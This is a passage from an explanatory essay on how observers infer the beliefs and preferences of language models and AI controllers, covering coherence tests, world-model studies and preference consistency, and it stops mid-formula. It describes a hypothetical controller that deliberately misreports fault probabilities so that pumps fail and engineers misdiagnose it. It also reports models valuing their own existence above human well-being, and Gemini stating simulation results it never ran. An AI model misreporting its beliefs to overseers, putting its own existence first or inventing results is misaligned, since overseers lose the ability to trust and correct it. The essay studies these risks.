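So far the agents have reasoned correctly from their beliefs and goals. An observer who also suspects faulty action selection has another unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function (its goal) and a planner (whatever turns the goal into behaviour, biases included). They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour when given that goal, because a planner can ignore the goal.

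Consider the controller that leaves a faulty pump running every time. At least four pairs fit it.

| Supposed goal | Supposed planner |
|---|---|
| Wreck the pump | Always picks the best act for the goal |
| Protect the pump | Always picks the worst act for the goal |
| Do exactly what it does | Takes whichever act brings the most reward at once |
| None | Follows a fixed list of responses |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so collecting more behaviour does not help. Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that this fails too. Any program for a pair must contain enough information to generate the behaviour. The pairs in the last two rows of the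 table need little more than that, so they are always among the simplest. A sensible account of a person must also include the size of each bias, for example that an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

The claim that sensible accounts are more complex is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The result about the first two rows does not depend on it. A programmer can turn one row into the other by reversing both the goal and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish an agent that pursues a bad goal well from one that pursues a good goal badly. These are roughly the two kinds of failure that the hot-mess debate is about.

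To tell whether beliefs or goals are at fault, an observer has to make assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that the agent makes random mistakes but chooses better acts more often than worse ones. Under this assumption, a controller that shuts down a faulty pump eight times out of ten has the goal of shutting it down, and one that never does so has the goal of keeping it running. Anyone who interprets scattered errors as accidents and consistent errors as a sign of a wrong goal is relying on the same assumption. It gives the wrong answer when the agent makes a systematic mistake, as people often do. If researchers can correctly guess the kind of mistake, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, they can instead specify it in advance and infer the goal and the strength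 of the bias together.

Another option is to examine how the system reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a strong hand. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are good, or she may want to lose to flatter him and expect to lose because he seems confident. She calls his bet in either case, but she uses a different procedure to decide, checking her cards in the first case and Bob's manner in the second. Researchers can inspect an AI's workings more easily than a person's, and some use probes that read its internal activity. They still have to establish that an internal quantity represents what its label suggests.

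### Comparing a stated belief with a choice

An observer can also ask a language model what it believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test whether the answer is related to the model's decisions in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a separate paper from the training study described earlier. They give a model a patient's details and ask for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they give it the same details and ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They do not tell it how bad each mistake would be, and they do not assume they know what it values.

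The first test is whether the stated probability contains all the information about the disease that the model used in its choice. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 0.3 and diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to be ill more often than the other 60, the model used information that its stated probability left out. The second test is whether, as the stated probability rises, the model shifts towards acts that are more valuable if the patient is ill. Both tests are necessary, because a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the first.

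The tests work only because the researchers assume that the value of an act depends on whether the patient is ill, not on the details in the file. Without that assumption, one could explain any behaviour by saying that the model values doing whatever it does with each file, as in the third row of the table above. The researchers accept that an observer cannot distinguish a belief about the disease from a preference that happens to vary with the disease, and choose to call it a belief.

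The researchers ran the tests on GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using 200 cases in each of four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, but often by a small margin. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and 15 per cent for Llama. The reduction was largest for heart disease, averaging 16 per cent across the models. On the second test, nine combinations clearly moved in the right direction, six were consistent with a weak move in that direction, and one, Llama on childhood fever, moved the wrong way.

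These models are no longer the latest, and some of the failures may be due to chance. The model states its probability in one conversation and acts in another, so if its reasoning happens to go astray in either, its action could fail to match the stated probability even if each conversation is consistent in itself.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when some nearly rational agent with the stated belief could have produced the same data. Passing therefore doesn't show that the model holds that belief. Suppose Ben always reported twice his real odds, so that he stated 1/2 whenever he believed 1/3. His reports would contain the same information as his beliefs and would rise and fall with them, so he would pass. The tests can detect a report disconnected from action, but they can't tell whether Ben has an unusual belief or an unusual use for money.

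### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder give a model 16 prompts for each case, whereas Yamin and colleagues use two questions. Three of the 16 ask how likely an event is, as a number or on a scale of five options. The other 13 ask for a yes-or-no decision, and 12 of these state a cut-off, how bad errors would be, or the terms of a bet. They collected 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden enemy in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments.

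If *z* is the hidden belief behind all 16 answers to a case, their formula for each decision is

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The number β has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, and α and β together fix the threshold at which the model is equally likely to give either answer. This simplicity is deliberate. If the formula could take any shape, one number could encode any behaviour at all, and a good fit would mean nothing.

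The researchers predicted highly capable models' held-back answers with a concordance between 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing would score 0.5. The predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers (R²). Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the strongest models, the formula also predicted decisions in an area and a style of question that the researchers had excluded when fitting it, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

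Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with capability across the nine models. For beliefs, this is evidence against the hot-mess hypothesis. The comparison is inexact because Smolin and Wilder measure agreement between answers to different questions about one short decision, while the hot-mess experiments measure variation between repeated attempts at the same task, some of them long.

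The method can also help locate a fault. Weaker models followed a hidden belief but applied the wrong threshold to it, and the threshold changed with the question's wording. They often needed a higher probability to say "yes" when the question described a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds the researchers plotted, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. If the pump controller behaved like the weaker models, its engineers could leave its estimates alone and correct how it applies the costs.

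That diagnosis depends on trusting the model's reports. Smolin and Wilder set the scale of *z* by assuming that the model's numerical answers are right on average about its own belief. If a model reported double its real odds, the method would adopt the inflated scale and find thresholds that were too high. For the best models, the numerical answer alone supplied over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers together, so a single question is usually enough for prediction, but this doesn't show that the answer's scale is right.

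It also matters which copy of the model the engineers question. The branching experiment showed that copies share only some of their beliefs, so questioning fresh copies reveals something about the model in general. To explain a particular shutdown, the engineers should question the copy that carried it out, with its reasoning still in place.

All three areas involve an unknown with two possible values, such as ill or not ill, and most of the decisions come with stated payoffs. Real agents often have to weigh many unknowns at once, and nobody tells them the payoffs. A model that follows stated payoffs in a test may act on different ones when none are stated.

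### Is there always a fact to find?

Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a model they can predict in this way really has beliefs. Interpretationists think it does, because on their view, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that any system predicted well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

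If this is right, there may sometimes be no fact about whether a belief or a goal is at fault. When two descriptions predict all of a system's possible behavior equally well, no hidden fact makes one of them true. This does not apply to Ann and Ben, who would react differently to the forecaster. The controller that never shuts the pump down is a harder case. An interpretationist looks for a description under which it is rational, and so will tend to say that it wants the pump to run. But suppose the engineers then find a misplaced minus sign in its code, which makes it choose the act with the highest expected cost. Most people would say that it was built to protect the pump and has a bug.

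Cases like this are a reason to look at more than behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* objects that interpretationism credits artificial systems with too many mental states. A more sceptical view compares language models to printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defends that view against the objection that models produce new text, but has more difficulty explaining how that text can refer to something new.

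Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" avoids part of this dispute. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that it has the same definition as the interpretationist's "belief", but Chalmers offers it as a new term, not as a theory of what belief is. The concept is enough for predicting a model's behavior, but it does not help engineers choose between two quasi-beliefs that fit the same record.

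The difficulty grows if the system can affect the outcome it bets on or has reasons to mislead. Baccelli mentions an archer who can win $100 by missing a target. Accepting the bet is weak evidence of the archer's skill, because the archer can miss on purpose. The same problem arises when engineers ask a controller that can break the pump to bet on a breakdown.

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. Suppose a controller correctly believes that pumps with a certain level of vibration have a 0.3 chance of a fault, but wants those pumps to fail. It reports 0.05 and leaves them running. Given the owners' costs, this would be the right choice if the controller believed the chance was 0.05, and because it treats all such pumps alike, its acts give no information beyond its reports. The engineers will eventually notice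 that three in ten of these pumps are faulty. They will probably conclude that the controller underestimates the risk and try to correct its beliefs.

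## How consistent are language models' beliefs?

A system's probabilities can break the rules of probability, or its world model (its internal picture of the world) can be fragmented. Researchers have tested for both faults, but mostly on different systems. Their tests of probabilities include frontier models, the most capable that companies offer, while their most detailed studies of world models use small networks they trained from scratch for one task.

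### Bets that lose whatever happens

Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.60 and also gives "not A" 0.60. For each event, the forecaster will use that probability as the price to buy or sell a ticket that returns 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A bookmaker can sell the forecaster both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one ticket will return 1, so the forecaster loses 0.20 whether or not A happens. If both probabilities were 0.40, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the forecaster for 0.80 and collect 1. Either set of bets is a Dutch book, and only prices that add up to 1 prevent both.

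The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a general version of this in 1937. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem this way. A finite set of probabilities allows no Dutch book, meaning no combination of bets that guarantees a loss, if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. So if an AI model's answers allow no Dutch book, no other test of coherence on the same answers can find a fault. The tester needs to know how the events are logically related, but not which of them happened.

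The size of the best Dutch book measures how incoherent the answers are. A bookmaker who may stake 1 in total would put half on each of the two tickets priced at 0.60 and be certain of winning 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. The smallest change that would make the forecaster coherent is also 0.10, which moves both probabilities to 0.50. These two figures always agree, so a guaranteed profit of 0.10 means that any coherent set of probabilities differs from the stated ones by at least ten percentage points on at least one claim.

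Early language models did badly on tests of this kind. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe earlier work in which researchers asked GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". The probabilities of A and B should add up to the same total as those of "A and B" and "A or B". GPT-4's answers systematically broke this rule, in much the same way as people's do.

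### Questions about the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used de Finetti's theorem to test fifteen models, including the recent frontier models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company and asked about the next day's return, using a fresh session for each question. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a sharp fall, a slight fall, a slight rise and a sharp rise, with one standard deviation as the border between slight and sharp. Combining these ranges gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "any fall" or "anything but a sharp rise". They then used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit.

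In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a slight fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a slight rise, and 0.8167 to "a slight fall or a slight rise", although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Suppose the model trades tickets that pay 1 if an event happens, at prices equal to its probabilities. A bookmaker who buys a third of a ticket on each separate event and sells a third of a ticket on the combined one makes 0.0334/3, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

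The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In the pump example, correcting an estimate of 0.3 by 0.2 percentage points would not change the decision to shut down, but correcting it by 20 points could lower it to the threshold of 0.1. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than the newer frontier models, at least with the default settings the researchers used. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, although accuracy varied much less than coherence, probably in part because nobody can predict the next day's return very well.

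Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B more closely by repeating the questions five times. 95 per cent of its answers were identical in every pass, so averaging them helped only a little. This fault is different from the one Hägele and colleagues measured. A model that answers 0.60 and 0.60 at every attempt has an error-incoherence of 0, but a bookmaker can beat it every time.

Incoherence grew when the questions had richer logical links. The researchers gave the model the returns of two stocks and added 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling slightly on the same day. The bookmaker's guaranteed profit was 0.0024 higher than with the separate questions about each stock. Some increase would be expected anyway, because extra events give the bookmaker more bets to choose from and can never reduce the profit. To account for this, the researchers also compared sets of equal size, each with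 four single-stock events and four joint events. In a "linked" set, the joint events covered every way in which one single-stock event could happen. For example, stock A could fall slightly while stock B fell sharply, fell slightly, rose slightly or rose sharply, and those four probabilities have to add up to the probability that A falls slightly. In a "dispersed" set, the joint events belonged to four different single-stock events, so their probabilities did not have to add up in this way. Linked sets gave a profit about 0.001 higher.

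Across all the sets, the linked and dispersed versions use the same 16 joint events, so the model's individual answers are probably no worse in the linked sets. But in those sets the answers must satisfy one more rule to be coherent. A model that seems coherent on isolated questions may seem much less coherent when a task depends on many connected ones.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers inserted a note from the person requesting the forecast, and some notes raised incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from notes that mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent or said that the person felt optimistic. Even mentioning a cup of coffee or a phone battery at 70 per cent made the answers less coherent. A number in the prompt may pull every answer towards it. If a model starts with 0.50 for a rise and 0.50 for no rise, and each moves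 a tenth of the way to 0.70, both become 0.52 and the total is 1.04 instead of 1. Some relevant additions also raised incoherence substantially, including a news headline about the company and instructions on how to make the forecast.

Asking all 14 questions in a single query instead reduced the guaranteed profit almost to zero. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently follow the rules of probability when the related events appear in the same prompt.

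### One conversation or several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much the same contrast with questions about politics, business and technology. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, none of which is a current frontier model. In separate chats, Gemini gave these answers:

| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
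| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win? | 55% | The two must add up to 100% |
| Will Nvidia's share price close below $150 in 2026? | 80% | Will it close below $140? | 90% | The second cannot be more likely |
| Will conflict between India and Pakistan kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | The two must be equal |

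The researchers used ten scenarios for each of the three rules. When they asked the questions in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions one after another in the same chat, Gemini's violation rate fell to 10 per cent, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of the 30 scenarios.

The figures for separate chats somewhat exaggerate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted any violation, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model could have contradicted itself even if asked the same question twice. In one pair, they also treated whether courts will "block" a set of postal voting rules as equivalent to whether courts will "strike down" those rules. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70 and 60 per cent may be sensible.

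Models are more consistent within a chat because they can see their earlier answers. A model that has already put a Democratic win at 50 per cent only has to subtract that from 100 to get the chance of a Republican win. This shows that it knows the two should add up to 100, but not that it had a settled view of the election beforehand. If another chat begins with the Republican question and the model answers 55 per cent, it will then put a Democratic win at 45 per cent. Each chat is coherent but the two disagree, which is an inconsistency only if both chats count as one system.

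Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number predicts a capable model's answers about an event. This is compatible with all this inconsistency, because the hidden numbers for "A" and "not A" can each predict the model's decisions well and still add up to 1.05 rather than 1.

### Changing beliefs in response to evidence

Coherence also applies to how beliefs change. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the earlier probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the new evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models follow this rule, using invented proteins so the models could not rely on anything they had read. They told the models how each protein's properties varied and what an experiment had found, then asked which protein the experiment had tested.

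In one example, four proteins started out equally likely. The experimental result practically ruled out two of them, and was about 29 times as likely under the third as under the fourth. The third should therefore get a probability of 29/30, or 0.967. Gemma gave it 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 when it could reason first. Without reasoning, every model tested updated badly and ended up giving the true answer far less probability than an ideal forecaster would have. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the correct probabilities in the simpler version of the task.

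A harder version required a calculation that has no exact formula. Gemini identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported results anyway. It gave one protein 0.847 when the correct figure was 0.261. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and answered 0.266. So when a problem is fully specified, reasoning and ordinary software can often correct incoherent updating.

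### A map in pieces

A system may also have beliefs that are each reasonable but inconsistent with one another. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), gave an example from his own life in Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These cannot all be true. He never believed all three together, because his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran roughly from north-east to south-west.

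Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes the general pattern as having information that is available for some purposes but not others. A sceptic could reply that "fragments" just redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain, because nobody has found fragments in Lewis's brain. Researchers can look for fragments more directly in a small neural network.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. The street plan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west", and the networks learned to predict the next turn without seeing a map. One network learned from shortest routes, one from slightly varied shortest routes and one from random routes. The largest had 1.5 billion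 parameters.

All three networks almost always predicted a legal turn, but this is a weak test of whether a network has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using the state of the board, will still make legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. They therefore also tested predictions beyond the next turn. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same onward journeys. The predictions of the network trained on random routes met this condition only about half the time, and those of the network trained on shortest routes only a tenth of the time.

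The researchers also tried to draw a map from the random-route network's directions. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have had to pass over other streets. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

Then they forced the networks to take detours. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes completed 99 per cent of its journeys. This fell to 69 per cent when random legal turns replaced 1 per cent of its choices, and to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The network trained on random routes still completed 97 per cent of its journeys when half its turns were random.

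### A good map and a lost driver

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-route network and found that it made errors largely because it lost track of its position. A driver with a perfect map will also take wrong turns for this reason, so the errors do not show that the network lacked a coherent map, as they had seemed to.

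The researchers could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. To find out whether the network used this information, they edited the activity as if the taxi had jumped to an intersection next to its destination. For 94 per cent of the intersections they tested, the network chose the correct final turn in more than half of the trials. The evidence that the network had learned which streets joined which intersections was good but less complete. It identified the correct next intersection for 77 per cent of streets in one test and 89 per cent in another.

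The network makes errors because it stores thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their representations overlap. The signal for the current position weakens on long journeys that are still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. The representation of a different intersection can then become the most active, and the network turns as if it were there. Most of these errors are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations.

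When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of journeys with no illegal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the success rate on detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. More than a quarter of the detours still failed, so either the network had other problems or the correction was too crude. Even so, the map reconstructed in 2024 was poor evidence about the map inside this network.

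In the two networks trained on shortest routes, however, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the current intersection for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, although both networks had usable information about the destination's direction. Having one part of a navigator's knowledge without the other is close to what Lewis meant by a fragment. The type of training data seems to have made the biggest difference, probably because a network trained only on efficient routes has little need to represent what lies off them. The training objective also matters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that teaching a network to predict several steps at once, on the same kind of shortest routes, helps it to represent what different routes have in common.

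In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravity should have done this easily, but this network's answers followed a different, meaningless law for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces did not appear in the network's internal representations either, even after training on up to 20 billion tokens. Unlike the taxi network, which had the map but lost track of its location, this one seems never to have learned the law. It could predict orbits without the law, as Kepler did from the geometry of ellipses long before Newton explained them.

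It is unclear how far these findings apply to frontier models. The taxi and orbit networks each learned one task from one kind of data, whereas a frontier model learns from many kinds of text and can write out its reasoning or consult a real map. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues did test general language models, now several generations old, on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but usually failed to recognise when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements.

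### Why the two faults can come apart

A Dutch book can sometimes expose fragmented beliefs. Suppose Lewis had given each of his three beliefs about Princeton a probability of 0.90. A bookmaker could have sold him three tickets for a total of 2.70, each paying 1 if one of the beliefs was true. At most two of them could be true, so Lewis would have got back at most 2. But the bookmaker would have had to think of combining those three beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar knew how their events were related because they had constructed them. Nobody has a list of how all of a model's beliefs about a city or a power station are related.

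A system can also have a usable world model but state poor probabilities. People give incoherent probabilities in experiments and still find their way around cities. Stating a probability is a separate skill from using what one knows, and a remark about a phone battery can change the probability a model states without changing what it has learned about the stock. If a system acts capably in many unfamiliar situations, this is some evidence that its world model is sound, even if its stated probabilities are incoherent.

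Coherent beliefs can also be false. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 per cent would be perfectly coherent. Similarly, a model that calculates the right probabilities for the invented proteins uses the table the researchers supplied. If the table were wrong, the model would give a confident wrong answer even though its calculation was correct.

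A controller's probabilities can still be wrong after a plant's engineers have made them consistent. Suppose the controller's plan of the plant swaps pumps 1 and 2. When pump 1 starts to vibrate, the controller gives pump 2 a 0.3 chance of being faulty and a 0.7 chance of being sound. These add up to 1, so no bookmaker could use them to make a certain profit. But 0.3 is above the shutdown threshold, so the controller shuts down pump 2 and leaves the faulty pump running. The engineers would find the mistake only by comparing the plan with the actual pipes.

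## How consistent are language models' preferences?

Researchers test preferences much as they test probabilities, by asking a model many separate questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. For example, a model that prefers repairing a worn pump to replacing it, and replacing it to running it slowly, should also prefer repairing it to running it slowly. A model can fail this test for several reasons, some of which produce nearly the same answers.

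### Five explanations for an apparent cycle

Suppose engineers ask a model to choose between each pair of these options many times, in fresh chats. The table shows how often it might choose the first option in each heading.

| What produces the choices | Repair over replace | Replace over run slowly | Run slowly over repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking with noise | 70% | 70% | 15% |
| A cyclic preference | 90% | 90% | 90% |
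| Three rankings that take turns | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| A habit of picking the first option listed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A noisy model has one ranking, with repair at the top and slow running at the bottom, but sometimes picks the lower option. If the engineers asked each question only once, its three answers would form a cycle about 15 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.15 in one direction plus 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.85 in the other). Repeating the questions shows that such a cycle is noise, because repair beats each alternative most of the time. A model with a cyclic preference keeps choosing in a circle however often the engineers ask, and in principle a trader could charge it a small fee for every swap.

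A model that alternates between rankings can appear to have cyclic preferences even though each ranking is consistent. Suppose it ranks three options, from best to worst, as repair, replace, run slowly in a third of chats; replace, run slowly, repair in another third; and run slowly, repair, replace in the rest. It then prefers repair to replacement in two-thirds of chats, replacement to running slowly in two-thirds, and running slowly to repair in two-thirds. A single ranking can contain at most two of these three preferences. So if every choice comes from some ranking, and the question doesn't affect which one, the percentages for the three preferences cannot add up to more than 200. Alternating rankings can therefore explain a cycle in which each preference appears two-thirds of the time, but not one in which each appears 90 per cent of the time.

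Preferences can also depend on wording or layout. A model that always picks the first option will seem to have cyclic preferences if the engineers list the options in the order of the headings. If they reverse the order, all three figures drop to 0. Averaging the two orders gives 50 per cent for each, which looks like indifference.

Finally, a model may have no ranking between two options, which is different from valuing them equally. Suppose the repair firm offers a free spare gasket, and the model always prefers the repair with the gasket to the repair without it. If the model valued the plain repair and the replacement equally, it would prefer the repair with the gasket to the replacement, but if it has no ranking between them, it may still have none after the gasket is added. Similarly, someone torn between two careers may still be torn after one of them offers £50 more. When the engineers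 insist on an answer, the model may pick the plain repair over the replacement, and later the replacement over the repair with the gasket. Those answers and its preference for the gasket form a cycle, but the engineers produced it by not accepting "neither" as an answer.

### Preferences over 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that large language models have consistent preferences and that this consistency grows with scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They asked about each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly, which gave them the percentage of the time a model chose each outcome.

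They fitted a utility model to these percentages. It gives each outcome a bell curve of values with a mean μ and a variance σ², so it allows for noise but has only one ranking of the means. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ*ₓ*² + σ*ᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, this gives Φ(1), or about 0.84. If one set of bell curves predicts a model's choices well, those choices fit together.

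The fit improved as models grew. Larger models were also more decisive, and in the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems, some of them troubling, emerge in language models. For example, some models valued their own existence more than human well-being.

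A low rate of cycles is good evidence that a model has a rough order of preference, but weaker evidence that it has a precise one. Three outcomes picked at random from such a varied list will often be far apart in value, and a model can rank those consistently while ranking outcomes that are close in value inconsistently.

### Seven steps on a ladder

*Incoherent Values?* describes a harder test that uses outcomes from the same collection. One can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, so the fit is weak evidence that the preferences extend to new cases. The researchers therefore varied one property of each outcome to produce seven versions, with three worse than the original and three better. For instance, the versions of an outcome about a generator could range from a poor generator to an excellent one.

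Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people revised 35 of them. To check that the steps were in a clear order, the researchers required GPT-5.5 to pick the better of two steps at least 95 per cent of the time and to put all seven back in order after a shuffle. They also discarded ladders if GPT-5.5 repeatedly found that something other than the intended property explained the order. They kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

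Next they had each model choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements about other matters, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a series of seven percentages showing how often the model chose each step. The percentages should never fall as the outcome improves. The series 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75, 90 passes this monotonicity test. It would fail if the fifth figure were below 50, because the model would be choosing a better outcome less often than a worse one. Each model produced 3,000 series, and its score is the percentage that passed.

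| OpenAI model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning raised the score of all three, and the middle-sized model did best with or without it. Among the other models, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent with reasoning.

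In these results, preferences did not become steadily more consistent as models got larger, but this is not a clean test of whether size matters. Only the GPT-5.4 family offered several sizes, and companies often train small models to imitate larger ones (distillation), which the researchers suspect may itself make preferences more consistent.

### How much does one wrong step matter?

A series fails if any of its six steps goes the wrong way, even slightly. If each step independently had a 92 per cent chance of going the right way, about 61 per cent of series would pass (0.92⁶). The average score across all 16 model configurations was 59.5 per cent, so a fault in roughly one step in twelve would be enough to explain it.

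The models do better on the study's less strict measures. On average, the closest curve without reversals accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in a series. In 77 per cent of series, the choices showed a statistically reliable trend along the ladder. The researchers also predicted choices they had held back from an outcome's position on its ladder and the statement it was compared with. Concordance averaged 0.92, compared with 0.66 after they shuffled the steps. So the models respond to how good an outcome is, but not reliably at every step.

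The strict test is too lenient in one respect. A model passes if it chooses the comparison statement every time, whatever the quality of the generator, because a series that never changes never falls. That preference may be sensible, but it doesn't show whether the model can keep seven generators in order. Opus 4.6 had the flattest curves of any model, and with reasoning on, only 58 per cent of its series showed a reliable trend, the lowest share in the study. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the monotonicity score but reduced the share of series with a trend. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from series in which the generator's quality did not affect the choice.

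When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time on average. The contradictions appeared when a model compared each step separately with something else. Similarly, language models' probabilities follow the rules of probability much better when related questions appear together.

Some of the reversals may also occur because a model does not rank the two options at all. A model that does not rank a better generator against a change in tax policy still has to answer "A" or "B", and may answer differently for two nearly identical generators. The researchers also suggest that models are least consistent on subjects where their training texts disagree, such as religion and personal freedom. But only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and three were about personal freedom, too few to support a conclusion about either subject.

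### Several rankings in one model

Averaging a model's answers can hide the difference between a confused model and one that has several clear rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looks for that difference in seven open models. The researchers asked about every pair of items in each of four 50-item sets: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They varied the wording, the order and the labels of the options.

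If a model has one ranking and independent noise, and it usually picks the first of three items over the second and the second over the third, it should pick the first over the third at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The noisy model in the pump example follows this rule, because it picks repair over slow running 85 per cent of the time and makes each of the other two choices 70 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS 20B broke the rule. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete. Almost every combination of model and task had more violations than noise could explain, and the violations remained when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order fixed.

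They then fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each choice it draws a ranking *k* with a certain probability, and then picks item *i* over item *j* with probability

α*ₖ*/2 + (1 − α*ₖ*) / (1 + e^(θ*ⱼₖ* − θ*ᵢₖ*)),

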